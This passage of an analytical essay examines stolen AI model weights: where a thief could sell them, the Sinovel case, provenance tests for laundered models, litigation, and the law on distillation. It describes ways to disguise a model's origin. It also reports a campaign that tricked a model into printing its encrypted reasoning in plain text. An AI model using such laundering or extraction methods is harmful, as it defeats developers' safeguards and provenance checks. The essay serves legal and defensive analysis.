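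DeepSeek's popularity gives some idea of where a thief's customers might be, because DeepSeek also offers a cheap model somewhat behind the best. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. American developers don't sell in any of these countries. DeepSeek's share was much lower in most other countries, though its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft sells competing models and based these estimates on its own data, but the pattern fits premise 5's prediction that a cheap alternative does best where the leading American models are absent.

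Those estimates cover DeepSeek's own service but not Chinese models that other organizations run. India's government said in January 2025 that it would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Later that year, a university in Abu Dhabi built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI program adopted Qwen as a base for its South-East Asian language model. Government-backed institutions in these countries evidently have no general objection to Chinese suppliers. A thief would benefit from that openness but would also have to compete with Qwen, which is free and legal.

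### The thief's sales and the developer's loss

The thief's revenue is a poor measure of what the developer loses. Suppose a thief sells $100 million worth of access in China in a year and $10 million worth in India. The developer loses nothing in China. In India, the thief sells 5 million tasks at $2 each. Perhaps half of those customers would otherwise have paid the developer $3 per task, while the rest would have used a free model or done without. The developer loses $7.5 million in sales, or $5 million after subtracting the $1 per task it saves by not running the model.

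In this example, 91 percent of the thief's sales are in China, a closed market, and all of the developer's loss comes from the other 9 percent, in India. Reporting a $110 million theft would therefore greatly overstate the harm. But the fact that the thief sold mainly in China doesn't show that there was no harm, because even if the Indian sales tripled next year, China would still account for about three-quarters of the total.

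Where the thief sells will depend on who the thief is. A Chinese AI company would probably sell first in China, where it has customers and could get approval. A broker or small hosting company from elsewhere lacks those advantages, and would find few people in Cuba or Belarus able to pay. It would do better in the contested markets, which have customers with money, payment systems that connect to the rest of the world, and courts that may take years to respond. Zelenyuk, the Russian who traded in stolen hacking tools, set up his second company in the Emirates.

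### American Superconductor and Sinovel

American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, made electronics and software that control wind turbines. The thief, China's largest turbine maker, Sinovel, sold almost nothing to AMSC's other customers because it was itself AMSC's main customer. According to TraderPlanet, about 75 percent of AMSC's revenue between April and December 2010 came from Sinovel.

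Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. On March 7, 2011, Karabasevic secretly copied the source code for the control software from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin, according to the indictment quoted in Green Building Law Update's *Criminal Conviction in Trade Secret Theft of the Wind* (2018). On March 31, Sinovel refused to accept AMSC's shipments. AMSC (2011) told investors that Sinovel seemed to be using up its existing stock. AMSC also cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $430 million to less than $355 million.

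In early June a Sinovel manager reported to Karabasevic that the modified software had passed a test on 21 turbines in Gansu, in northwestern China. Fox Business reported in *Federal judge fines Chinese wind turbine maker $1.5 million* that AMSC's field workers found unauthorized copies on Sinovel's turbines that month. By then Sinovel had abandoned contracts to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services. AMSC's annual revenue fell to about $77 million, from $287 million the year before.

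Sinovel argued in court that it ended the relationship because AMSC broke the contract, as WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018) reported. A Wisconsin jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. The judge found that the theft had cost AMSC more than $550 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. AMSC also lost almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. Sinovel paid a $1.5 million fine, the most the law then allowed, and agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss.

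The stolen software did reach the United States, where Sinovel installed it in several turbines in Massachusetts, including one in Charlestown, Boston, in October 2011. The American companies that built those turbines then helped prosecutors convict Sinovel, which also agreed to pay $850,000 to the operators, according to the law firm Orrick. This roughly fits premises 1 and 3, under which local businesses in a defended market should side against the thief once they know about the theft. But the Massachusetts turbines were a tiny part of Sinovel's business, and keeping them out would have saved AMSC almost nothing, because its loss was in China.

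For AMSC, China was a contested market. Sinovel hurt AMSC by no longer buying from it, which shows that a thief can do great damage without selling the stolen product to anyone. No bank or marketplace had a chance to refuse the software, because Sinovel put it on turbines it made itself. A large company in India or the Gulf could similarly cancel its contract with a model's developer and run the stolen weights on its own machines, and its customers might never know.

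None of the leading American developers could lose as much in China as AMSC did, because they barely sell there. They also seem less dependent on any one foreign buyer. Anthropic's foreign customers together provided about a third of its revenue in 2025, so no single one could have come close to the 75 percent of AMSC's revenue that came from Sinovel. Anthropic depends heavily on Amazon and Google, but both own stakes in it and would risk far too much in American courts by stealing from it. A theft like Sinovel's would still hurt an AI developer, but it probably wouldn't ruin the company unless several large customers did it at once.

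### Entering a closed market later

A developer that sells nothing in a closed market today may still hope to enter it later. For example, the United States ended its main sanctions program against Syria in mid-2025, though none of the three developers' 2026 lists includes the country. Russia might open after a peace settlement. If a thief's service is already established when the developer arrives, the developer will win fewer customers.

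For a single theft, this loss is likely to be small. Syria is poor, and China, the large closed market, looks less likely to open. The developer would need permission from both the Chinese and US governments, and Zhou notes that Anthropic warned investors of new restrictions from both. Even if China opened in 2030, a model stolen in 2026 would be long out of date. Any lasting harm would come from the customers and engineers the thief had gained in the meantime. Chinese AI companies already have plenty of both, so stolen weights would make only a small difference to the developer's chances.

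### Lower prices elsewhere

The developer can lose more by cutting its prices than by losing customers to the thief. Suppose it sells 50 million tasks a year in India at $3 each, of which $2 is profit, and the thief takes 2.5 million of them. If the developer does nothing, it loses $5 million in profit. If it cuts its price to $2 and wins those customers back, it earns $2.5 million from them but gives up $1 on each of the other 47.5 million tasks, which leaves it $45 million worse off than doing nothing. A sensible developer would therefore tolerate a small thief for a while, and would match the thief's price only if it expected to lose a large part of the market.

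A price cut in India may also spread to richer countries. Multinational companies can move their AI purchases to an Indian subsidiary, and a buyer in Chicago who learns the Indian price can demand a discount. Suppose the developer earns 10 percent of its revenue in contested markets and 90 percent in defended ones. A 30 percent price cut in the contested markets costs it 3 percent of revenue, but a discount of only 5 percent in the defended markets costs it 4.5 percent. The developer can limit the spread by offering cheaper versions with fewer features or by restricting the lower price to customers with local bank accounts, but large companies are good at getting around such restrictions.

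Finally, a stolen model's output can be sold in a defended market even if the model itself can't be. Suppose a software contractor in Manila uses stolen weights to write code for American clients. Its competitors in Ohio pay the developer full price, so the contractor can underbid them. As they lose business, they buy less from the developer. The American clients have never used the stolen model and may not know it exists, so the barriers around the defended market don't stop them from buying the code.

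## Laundering, and proving where a model came from

The contractor in Manila has no reason to tell American clients that a stolen model wrote their code. Until someone can link a product to the developer's weights, the chip rules are the only legal barrier that still works against a thief.

Laundering means altering, renaming or passing on stolen weights so that their origin is hard to show. An expert who has the suspect's weights can usually still tell where they came from. Tests are less reliable when the developer can only send questions to the suspect's service, and a thief who sells hosted access never has to publish the weights. Solid proof will therefore often require a court order to inspect the weights, and the developer needs some evidence to get one.

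### How weights change on the way to market

The simplest way to launder a stolen model is to rename it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, and they cite an earlier study in which more than 60 percent of models had no documented parent. Uploaders don't have to name a parent, and nobody checks the ones they name, so a stolen model with no history would look normal on the site.

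A thief can also train the model further, which changes its style and skills, or merge it with another model by blending their weights. The thief can compress the model by storing each weight less precisely (quantization) or by cutting out parts of the network (pruning). The thief can also sell through intermediaries. If a shell company supplies a reseller and the reseller supplies a software vendor, the vendor can honestly say that it bought the model from an established business.

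Honest companies make all of these alterations every day, so an altered model is not suspicious in itself. Light alterations cost little, but heavy ones cost more and can damage the model. A thief who retrained the model until nothing recognizable remained might spend much of the money the theft was supposed to save.

### What each test needs

Provenance tests differ mainly in the access they require. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tests that need only a model's answers from tests that need its internal signals or its weights. The main kinds are these:

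| Test | What the developer needs | What it assumes | What limits false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both models' weights | Recognizable parts of the original remain | The calculated odds of a chance match, or a comparison with unrelated models |
| Comparing answers | Permission or ability to question the suspect | A derived model still answers like its parent | A comparison with unrelated models |
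| Planted triggers | The same, plus a trigger planted before the theft | The trigger survives later changes | A response that no other model would give |
| Traces of training order | The suspect's answers, plus the developer's training records | The developer shuffled its training data | The calculated odds of a chance match |

### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain in the finished model. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that models with different random starts kept different signatures even after training on the same data in the same order. A defendant therefore can't explain away matching weights by saying that both companies trained their models on the same internet data.

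*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small processing units, and the random start largely determines which unit does which job. For every unit in one model, the researchers find the most similar unit in the other. If one model came from the other, the best match for unit 500 is usually unit 500, while in unrelated models it could be anywhere in the layer. The researchers calculate a p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would line up at least this well by chance, and combine the results from all the layers.

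The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its parent's original training. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly classified them as unrelated.

The exact p-values hold only if nobody has deliberately disguised the weights. For disguised models, the researchers designed another test, which lacks the mathematical guarantee. With it, they could still identify a model after retraining individual layers from scratch, and the results for the 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance.

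Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared five tests on one benchmark. With each test set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated model pairs, the weakest detected 37 percent of the related pairs and their own detected all of them. Their test also identified a small model after they had replaced its vocabulary and trained it on 12 billion more tokens. It found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, two very large models from different companies. Adding random noise was a poor way to hide a model's origin, because the altered models scored close to chance on a standard exam while the match stayed nearly perfect.

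Compression affects some tests more than others. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a similarity of 0.998 between a heavily quantized model and its parent, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Pruning weakens detection more than quantization does. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one older test found almost no trace of the parent after pruning, and another gave similarities below 0.58. The paper's own test scored close to 1 on every model that had only been through further training.

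Merging leaves clear evidence of a model's parents. A merged model is roughly a weighted average of its parents, so an expert who has the likely parents can estimate how much each contributed. Bin Adil and Aamir did this for a model whose maker had published the proportions as 36, 34 and 30 percent, and their estimates were within about one percentage point. Their software still did not certify that the model was a merge, because two of the parents were too similar. They designed it this way because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed theft.

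In their main trial, the software attributed all 13 derived models to the right parent and wrongly flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A test that wrongly flags nearly 3 percent of unrelated pairs could also get through 107 without a mistake. The software failed on a model whose makers had stacked copies of the parent's layers to make a deeper network. Zhang and Goldstein's test identified exactly which layers had been copied into that model, so a developer should run several tests before concluding that a suspect model was not derived from its own.

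### Comparing the answers

If the developer can't inspect the suspect model's weights, it can compare how the two models behave. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends thousands of random sentence openings to both models and counts how often they choose the same next token. The test then compares the suspect with unrelated "control" models in the same way. Suppose the suspect agrees with the developer's model on 45 percent of the openings and with the closest control on 30 percent. With 3,000 openings, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the test reports that the suspect derives from the developer's model.

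Across more than 600 public models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct. Nearly all the matches were correct when the researchers named one suspected parent in advance instead of searching through many. But the largest of these models had 4 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading commercial model.

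With more questions, the test found more of the derived models, but it also began to pick up resemblances between models that had no common origin, so the accusations did not become more accurate. The choice of controls also mattered, and a defendant's lawyer would certainly ask who made it. With only four controls, chosen at random, about 55 percent of the matches were correct on one set of models and less than 10 percent on another.

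The main weakness of using similar behavior to prove theft is that models can behave alike for innocent reasons, such as similar training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that independently trained models sometimes resemble each other more than a derived model resembles its parent. A model trained only on the outputs of the developer's model may also answer like it, without containing any of the stolen weights.

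Further training can also hide a real relationship. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the first token of their answers. The test placed a model that Nvidia had openly built on Meta's Llama closer to Alibaba's Qwen models than to any Llama model, apparently because Nvidia had trained it so heavily. At one setting, the test rejected 7.3 percent of 165 genuine claims of identity and accepted 7.3 percent of 27,060 false ones.

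### Planted triggers and training order

A developer can do better by planting a secret phrase and response in its model before any theft, as Banerjee suggests. If the response is a random ten-digit number, an unrelated model would produce it by accident about once in ten billion tries. The developer should lodge a dated record of the phrase and response with someone independent, or the defendant will say that the developer searched for odd coincidences afterwards.

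Some triggers last much better than others. *DNF* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave marked models two modest rounds of further training. One older type of trigger stopped working completely, while another still worked every time. A trigger also loses much of its value once the developer reveals it in a lawsuit.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way to get similar evidence without planting anything. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model predicts the examples it saw late in training slightly better than those it saw early. The developer can therefore test the suspect model on examples from its own training records and check whether the model predicts the later ones better. Because the order was random, an unrelated model's predictions would correlate with it only by chance, so the p-value is exact whatever data the suspect model's maker used.

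They tried this on more than 40 models derived from public ones with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most one in 100 million. Three of the models that gave much weaker results had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their makers had hidden the origin only by damaging the model. The method also showed that a model popular with researchers had been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one named in its documentation.

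The same researchers also looked for traces in published text, without querying the suspect model. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens of the suspect model's output. Another needed only a few hundred, but the developer would have to repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order, which would be expensive for a leading model.

This kind of test suits a thief who sells hosted access, because the developer needs only the suspect's answers and its own records. The developer may be reluctant to disclose those records in court because they could help competitors or people suing it over copyright. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles.

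### One thief among 2,000 suspects

A test with a low error rate can still produce mostly false accusations if the developer tries it on enough models. Suppose the developer knows someone has copied its weights and questions 2,000 services, one of which is using them. The test detects a real copy 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated models. The developer should expect about 20 false matches and probably the real one, so each match has only about a 4 percent chance of being right. At the 7.3 percent error rate in *One Token Is Enough*, the developer would get about 146 false matches, and that chance would fall below 1 percent.

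Other evidence makes the same match much more convincing. If login records and a suspicious resignation have already narrowed the search to ten companies, one of which is guilty, a match is right about 91 percent of the time. Running a different test on the 20 or so matches would also help, if the two tests don't make the same mistakes. Two tests that both compare answers often make the same mistakes, because a model with similar training data can produce a false match on both.

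Some methods account for the number of comparisons from the start. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that returns a shortlist of possible source models instead of a single one. In a trial with 50 candidates, two of which were related to the model in question, the shortlist included the related models 96 percent of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

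Access to the weights largely removes the problem of false matches. If unrelated models match only once in 100 million comparisons, about one in 50,000 searches through 2,000 models would produce a false match. Mixing up two files would then be a more likely cause of a false match than coincidence. A match from a broad search of hosted services is therefore a good reason to investigate further and, with some supporting evidence, to ask a court for the suspect's weights, but it is not enough to win a civil case, in which the developer must show that its claim is more likely true than not.

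### When the accused denies it

On July 4, 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how much the weights varied within each layer of a model, then compared the pattern across layers between models. The patterns in Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

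The accusers also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported. A former employee claimed that Pangu had reused parts of Qwen, according to a press report summarized in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

Huawei denied the accusation the next day. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the company said it had not made Pangu by further training another firm's model, and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own chips. It also said it had followed the relevant rules when using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That code could explain the copyright notice, because a company can use another firm's code without copying its weights.

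The correlation is suspicious but doesn't prove copying. The main comparison covered only twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so it is hard to say how often unrelated models would score as high as Pangu did. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. In February 2026, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin". The dispute seems never to have reached a court. Alibaba had released that version of Qwen under a license that allows commercial reuse, so even proof of copying would mainly have shown that Huawei misdescribed its work and failed to give credit.

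Two other disputes ended quickly because somebody confessed. In one, users in June 2024 accused a group that included Stanford students of copying the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 to make Llama3-V. According to Zhang and Goldstein, the evidence included Llama3-V's ability to read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions, an ability that worked much like a planted trigger. The students apologized and withdrew the model.

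In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a compressed model called Miqu on Hugging Face. People noticed that it answered like a model from the French company Mistral, and within days Mistral's chief executive said that a customer's employee had leaked it. Zhu and colleagues later compared weights and confirmed that Miqu derived from Meta's Llama 2, which Mistral had used as its starting point. They could do this because Llama 2's weights are public. Only someone with Mistral's own file could have tied Miqu to Mistral in the same way.

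A commercial thief who risks hundreds of millions of dollars in damages is more likely to behave like Huawei than like the students, whether or not Huawei's denial was true. The developer should therefore expect to need a court.

### Pleading that a secret is inside the model

A plaintiff in an American court must normally allege facts that make its claim plausible before it can demand evidence from the defendant. xAI's suit against OpenAI failed at this stage. The law firm Beck Reed Riden describes several cases in which plaintiffs got further by using facts they could observe without access to the defendant's internal evidence.

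In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), a maker of design software pointed out that a rival's product had the same peculiar bugs as its own, and the judge let the case continue. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive of taking its source code to a new rival, AllRide. Ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. The judge granted an injunction before trial, even though WeRide had not been able to compare the two companies' code.

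A developer whose weights have been stolen could plead its case the same way. It would describe how and when the file left its network, report that the suspect's service responds to a planted trigger, and argue that the suspect lacked the money, chips or time to train such a model itself. The argument about time is weaker than it was for WeRide, because the suspect can say it started from a free model. That explanation is hard to believe only if the suspect's model is clearly better than any free one.

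The law firm's worry about models that nobody fully understands is serious when the thief took source code or research notes. It matters much less for weights, because the developer only has to show that its numbers are in the defendant's file, not explain what they do.

Merged models fall somewhere in between. If a tenth of the defendant's model came from the developer, the defendant is probably still using the secret, but it will argue that it owes only a tenth of the damages. An expert could estimate the share from the weights, but estimating how much that share contributed to the product's sales is much harder. The "derivative models" clause in the 2027 defense bill raises a similar question about when an altered model becomes a different model.

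### Getting the defendant's weights

Once a developer's lawsuit survives the first challenge, federal rules let the developer demand relevant files that the defendant possesses or controls, as long as the burden is proportionate to the stakes. The weights are highly relevant in a dispute over whether one file came from another. A judge can also order earlier disclosure for good cause, such as when the developer is seeking an urgent injunction. If a cloud host holds the file, the developer can subpoena the host.

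The defendant will object that its weights are a trade secret too. Judges in software cases often answer this objection by letting only outside experts see the material. In the *New York Times* copyright suit, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers it had set up for them. Provenance tests make this easier because the expert doesn't need to take away a copy. Bin Adil and Aamir's software reduces a model with 7 billion weights to a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes, so a neutral expert could compare two models without either company seeing the other's file.

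The judge must then decide whether to admit the expert's conclusions. American judges consider, among other things, whether other scientists have tested the method and whether it has a known error rate. Weight tests with exact p-values should do well on both. A similarity score without a reliable comparison group, like the one in the Pangu dispute, would be easier to exclude. No American court seems to have ruled on a provenance test for a language model.

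The defendant might delete the file before anyone can examine it. Beck Reed Riden advises plaintiffs to send a written demand to preserve evidence no later than the day they sue. Destroying evidence after that is very risky. In 2020, the judge in the WeRide case ruled against AllRide without a trial because it had destroyed emails and other records.

Evidence is harder to get from foreign defendants. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that American judges may order disclosure despite such laws. If the company still refuses, the judge can treat it as proved that the company's model came from the developer's file. A company with American customers and assets has good reason to avoid that finding.

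A thief with no assets in the United States can ignore the case. The developer would then probably win by default, because the court generally accepts a plaintiff's factual claims when the defendant doesn't appear. But no expert would have examined the thief's weights, so a court in India or the Emirates might well want its own proof of where the model came from before enforcing the judgment.

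## Distillation from a service and from stolen weights

A thief who expects an expert to compare weights can sell a new model instead of the stolen one. The thief runs the stolen model in private, saves its answers and trains the new model on them. Because the new model starts from its own random weights, comparing its weights with the stolen ones reveals no link to the developer.

A company can also do this without stealing anything, by training on answers it buys from the developer's service. US agencies allege that six Chinese companies have done so on a huge scale. The law treats three situations differently:

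- An outsider buys answers from the developer's service and trains a model on them.
- A thief trains a new model on answers from the stolen one.
- A third party, who may know nothing about the theft, trains on the thief's new model.

The developer has a weak trade secret claim against the outsider, a good one against the thief and almost none against the third party. But it may struggle to prove that someone is a thief and not an outsider.

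### What the weights add

In distillation, a student model learns from answers supplied by a teacher model. A thief who has the teacher's weights gets much more out of distillation than a customer does.

| | Outsider with accounts | Thief with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Few or none | All |
| Hidden reasoning | Summaries, unless a trick extracts the original | All |
| Number of questions | Limited by the developer | Limited only by the thief's chips |
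| Quality of answers | The developer can spoil answers to suspicious accounts | Always the original |
| Traces | Accounts, payments and internet addresses | None after the theft |
| New versions | Available until the developer blocks the account | None without another theft |

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. After "The capital of Australia is", the model might give Canberra 92 percent, Sydney 5 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. A customer usually sees only "Canberra", but a thief with the weights can see the whole list, including how much probability the model gave each wrong answer.

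The thief can train the student to copy that list by reducing the sum of −*p* log *q* over all tokens, where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. A customer who sees only "Canberra" has to treat *p* as 1 for that word and 0 for everything else. The customer could estimate the teacher's probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but measuring Sydney's 5 percent with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 475 answers.

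In a 2015 paper on distillation, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google trained a speech recognizer on 3 percent of their recordings. It classified 44.5 percent of test sounds correctly when trained on the correct labels, and 57.0 percent when trained on the probabilities from a model trained on all the recordings. Training on all the recordings gave 58.9 percent. A 2015 speech recognizer is only a distant guide to today's language models, but the result shows how much a student model can gain from the full list of probabilities.

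A thief running the weights could also read all of the model's reasoning. Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hide most of it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, companies that build on Claude receive its reasoning only in encrypted form. The service adds the encryption after the model has written the text, so the thief's copy would produce it unencrypted.

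In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in published software. A student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The student trained on the full reasoning therefore had about 30 percent fewer failures. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage in coding and defensive security work.

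Distilling from stolen weights instead of the developer's service saves relatively little money. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, which would cost about $160,000 to produce at RAND's estimated running cost. A rival that can afford to train a large model can also afford to pay several times that for the same answers from the service. The main advantage of the stolen weights is that the developer can't see the questions or cut off the answers.

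### Training on answers from the service

Sokhansanj argues that an outsider who trains a model on purchased answers is not stealing a trade secret. Trade secret law requires the developer to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, but the developer sells its ordinary answers to anyone with an account. Copyright doesn't help the developer either, because the outsider never copies its code and the answers have no human author. Patent law is also a poor fit, and the leading developers haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

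The Defend Trade Secrets Act also permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. A radio maker may buy a competitor's radio and take it apart. An outsider can argue that asking a model questions and learning from the answers is also reverse engineering.

The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in Mondaq, gives the best argument on the other side. It relies on *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a case about a secret database of life insurance prices. The public could look up quotes from it on a website, and the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them in four days. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, accepted that no single quote was a secret, but held that taking so many by machine might be improper, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could." In 2024 the same court upheld a finding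 that the defendants had misappropriated the database.

The law firm thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to mass distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees because Compulife's case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. The database seems to be the more important difference. Each quote came directly from it, so a bot that collected enough quotes copied a large part of the secret, whereas an outsider who has collected 16 million answers from Claude still has none of its weights.

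The developer could reply that its secret is everything the model has learned, and that it chose to release this only through controlled answers. Mondaq quotes an analysis that takes this view. But courts want a more exact description of a secret than "everything the model has learned".

The developer's case may be stronger if the outsider broke the service's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. The law firm considers it an open question whether breaking such terms makes the acquisition improper. Sokhansanj objects that if every breach counted, the idea of theft would have no limit. Using fake accounts is more serious, because the Act lists misrepresentation among improper means. Even then, the developer must show that the outsider acquired a secret.

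The developer may do better under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break this law by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though he did it for a bribe. An outsider who uses a valid account for a forbidden purpose is in a similar position, but one who opens accounts under false names after being banned is getting around a barrier. Sokhansanj compares this to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials to get records from a state website.

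A company can also claim that it used the answers to check its own model, not to train it. Both uses involve sending large numbers of organized questions and saving the answers, so the developer might need the company's training records to tell which one occurred. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and said it was standard practice to validate one AI with others. A ruling that distillation is theft could therefore hurt American developers too.

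Sokhansanj has the better argument about ordinary answers, but accepts that the case would be different if outsiders obtained full hidden reasoning. In July 2026, Sokhansanj wrote that there was no evidence that this had happened.

That September, OpenAI disclosed a distillation campaign. Users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. There were 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign.

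Encrypting the reasoning is good evidence that OpenAI tried to keep it secret, and tricking the model into outputting it looks much less like ordinary reverse engineering. A trade secret claim over the reasoning transcripts would be much stronger than one over ordinary answers, but it would cover only what the users extracted, not the whole model.

### Training on answers from the stolen model

A thief who trains a student model on the stolen model's outputs has a much weaker defense than an outsider who distills from the service. No court seems to have decided such a case, but under the Seventh Circuit's broad reading of "use" in the Motorola case, running stolen weights to produce training data is almost certainly a use of the trade secret. The reverse engineering exception shouldn't help the thief, because it protects people who obtained the product lawfully.

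A product can benefit from a trade secret without containing it. TianRui's railway wheels were made with a secret casting process but had no trade secret inside them, and the Federal Circuit still upheld the ban on importing them. The stolen model has much the same role in making the student as the casting process had in making the wheels. This weakens the thief's best argument, which is that the student contains none of the stolen numbers, so the thief should be free to sell it even if making it was unlawful.

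The European rule on infringing goods fits even better because it expressly covers goods whose production benefits from a stolen secret, though it applies only if a court accepts that the student model counts as goods.

The thief could also argue for a smaller penalty. If the student model learned only from ordinary answers, which the service would have sold for $500,000, the thief could say that the theft saved it $500,000, not the billions the developer spent on training. This argument is weak if the developer refuses to sell to the thief, and it fails if the student learned from hidden reasoning, which the developer doesn't sell to anyone.

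American judges also often limit a ban to the length of the head start that the theft gave the defendant. If an honest rival could have built an equally good model in eight months, the ban on the student model might last only eight months.

The developer must first prove that the student model learned from the stolen file, but a student trained on the service's answers may resemble the developer's model just as closely. The thief might therefore try to escape a theft claim by admitting to buying answers through a reseller, which may be only a breach of contract.

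The developer's records could show that this story is false. If the defendant trained on 50 billion tokens of Claude's answers, but Anthropic can find only a few million tokens sent to accounts linked to the defendant, the defendant has to explain where it got the rest. It can say the rest came through resellers whose accounts Anthropic never connected to it. It would have more trouble explaining exact copies of Claude's hidden reasoning in its training data, but the developer would probably need a court order to see that data.

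### Training on the thief's new model

Suppose the thief publishes the student's weights under a permissive license, and a start-up in Berlin trains its own model on the student's answers. The start-up has never received the developer's weights or any answers from the developer's model, and it has no reason to suspect a theft. It should therefore not be liable under either American or European law.

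A warning letter makes the legal position less certain. In the United States, the developer would have to argue that the start-up is using a secret it has never seen, after two rounds of training have changed the secret's form. In Europe, the developer could argue that the start-up's product still benefits significantly from the theft. Courts would probably be more reluctant to accept these arguments with each further round of training.

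Beck Reed Riden raises a similar problem for a start-up that unknowingly builds on a model distilled from a service. The rules on innocent buyers assume that a secret passes between identifiable people or companies, and it isn't clear how they apply to a file that anyone can download. If the original distiller only bought answers from the service, there may have been no stolen secret, and the start-up may not be liable.

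A stolen model's abilities can therefore reach defended markets through companies that the developer can't successfully sue. American companies already use models from some of the Chinese developers accused of distillation, so a free student model with an unclear history would not seem unusual.

### What the United States alleges

The public record from 2026 is about distillation through services. It shows how much Chinese companies want American models' answers, but it contains no confirmed case of anyone distilling a model from stolen weights.

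In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Lawfare, Google reported a separate attack on its Gemini model involving 100,000 queries.

On April 23 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, alleged in a memorandum (NSTM-4) that foreign groups, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to distill American models (ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). He wrote that the resulting models appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The Chinese embassy called the claims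 "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's recently released Fable model to build Kimi K3, but did not explain how the government knew. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Moonshot did not reply to a request for comment.

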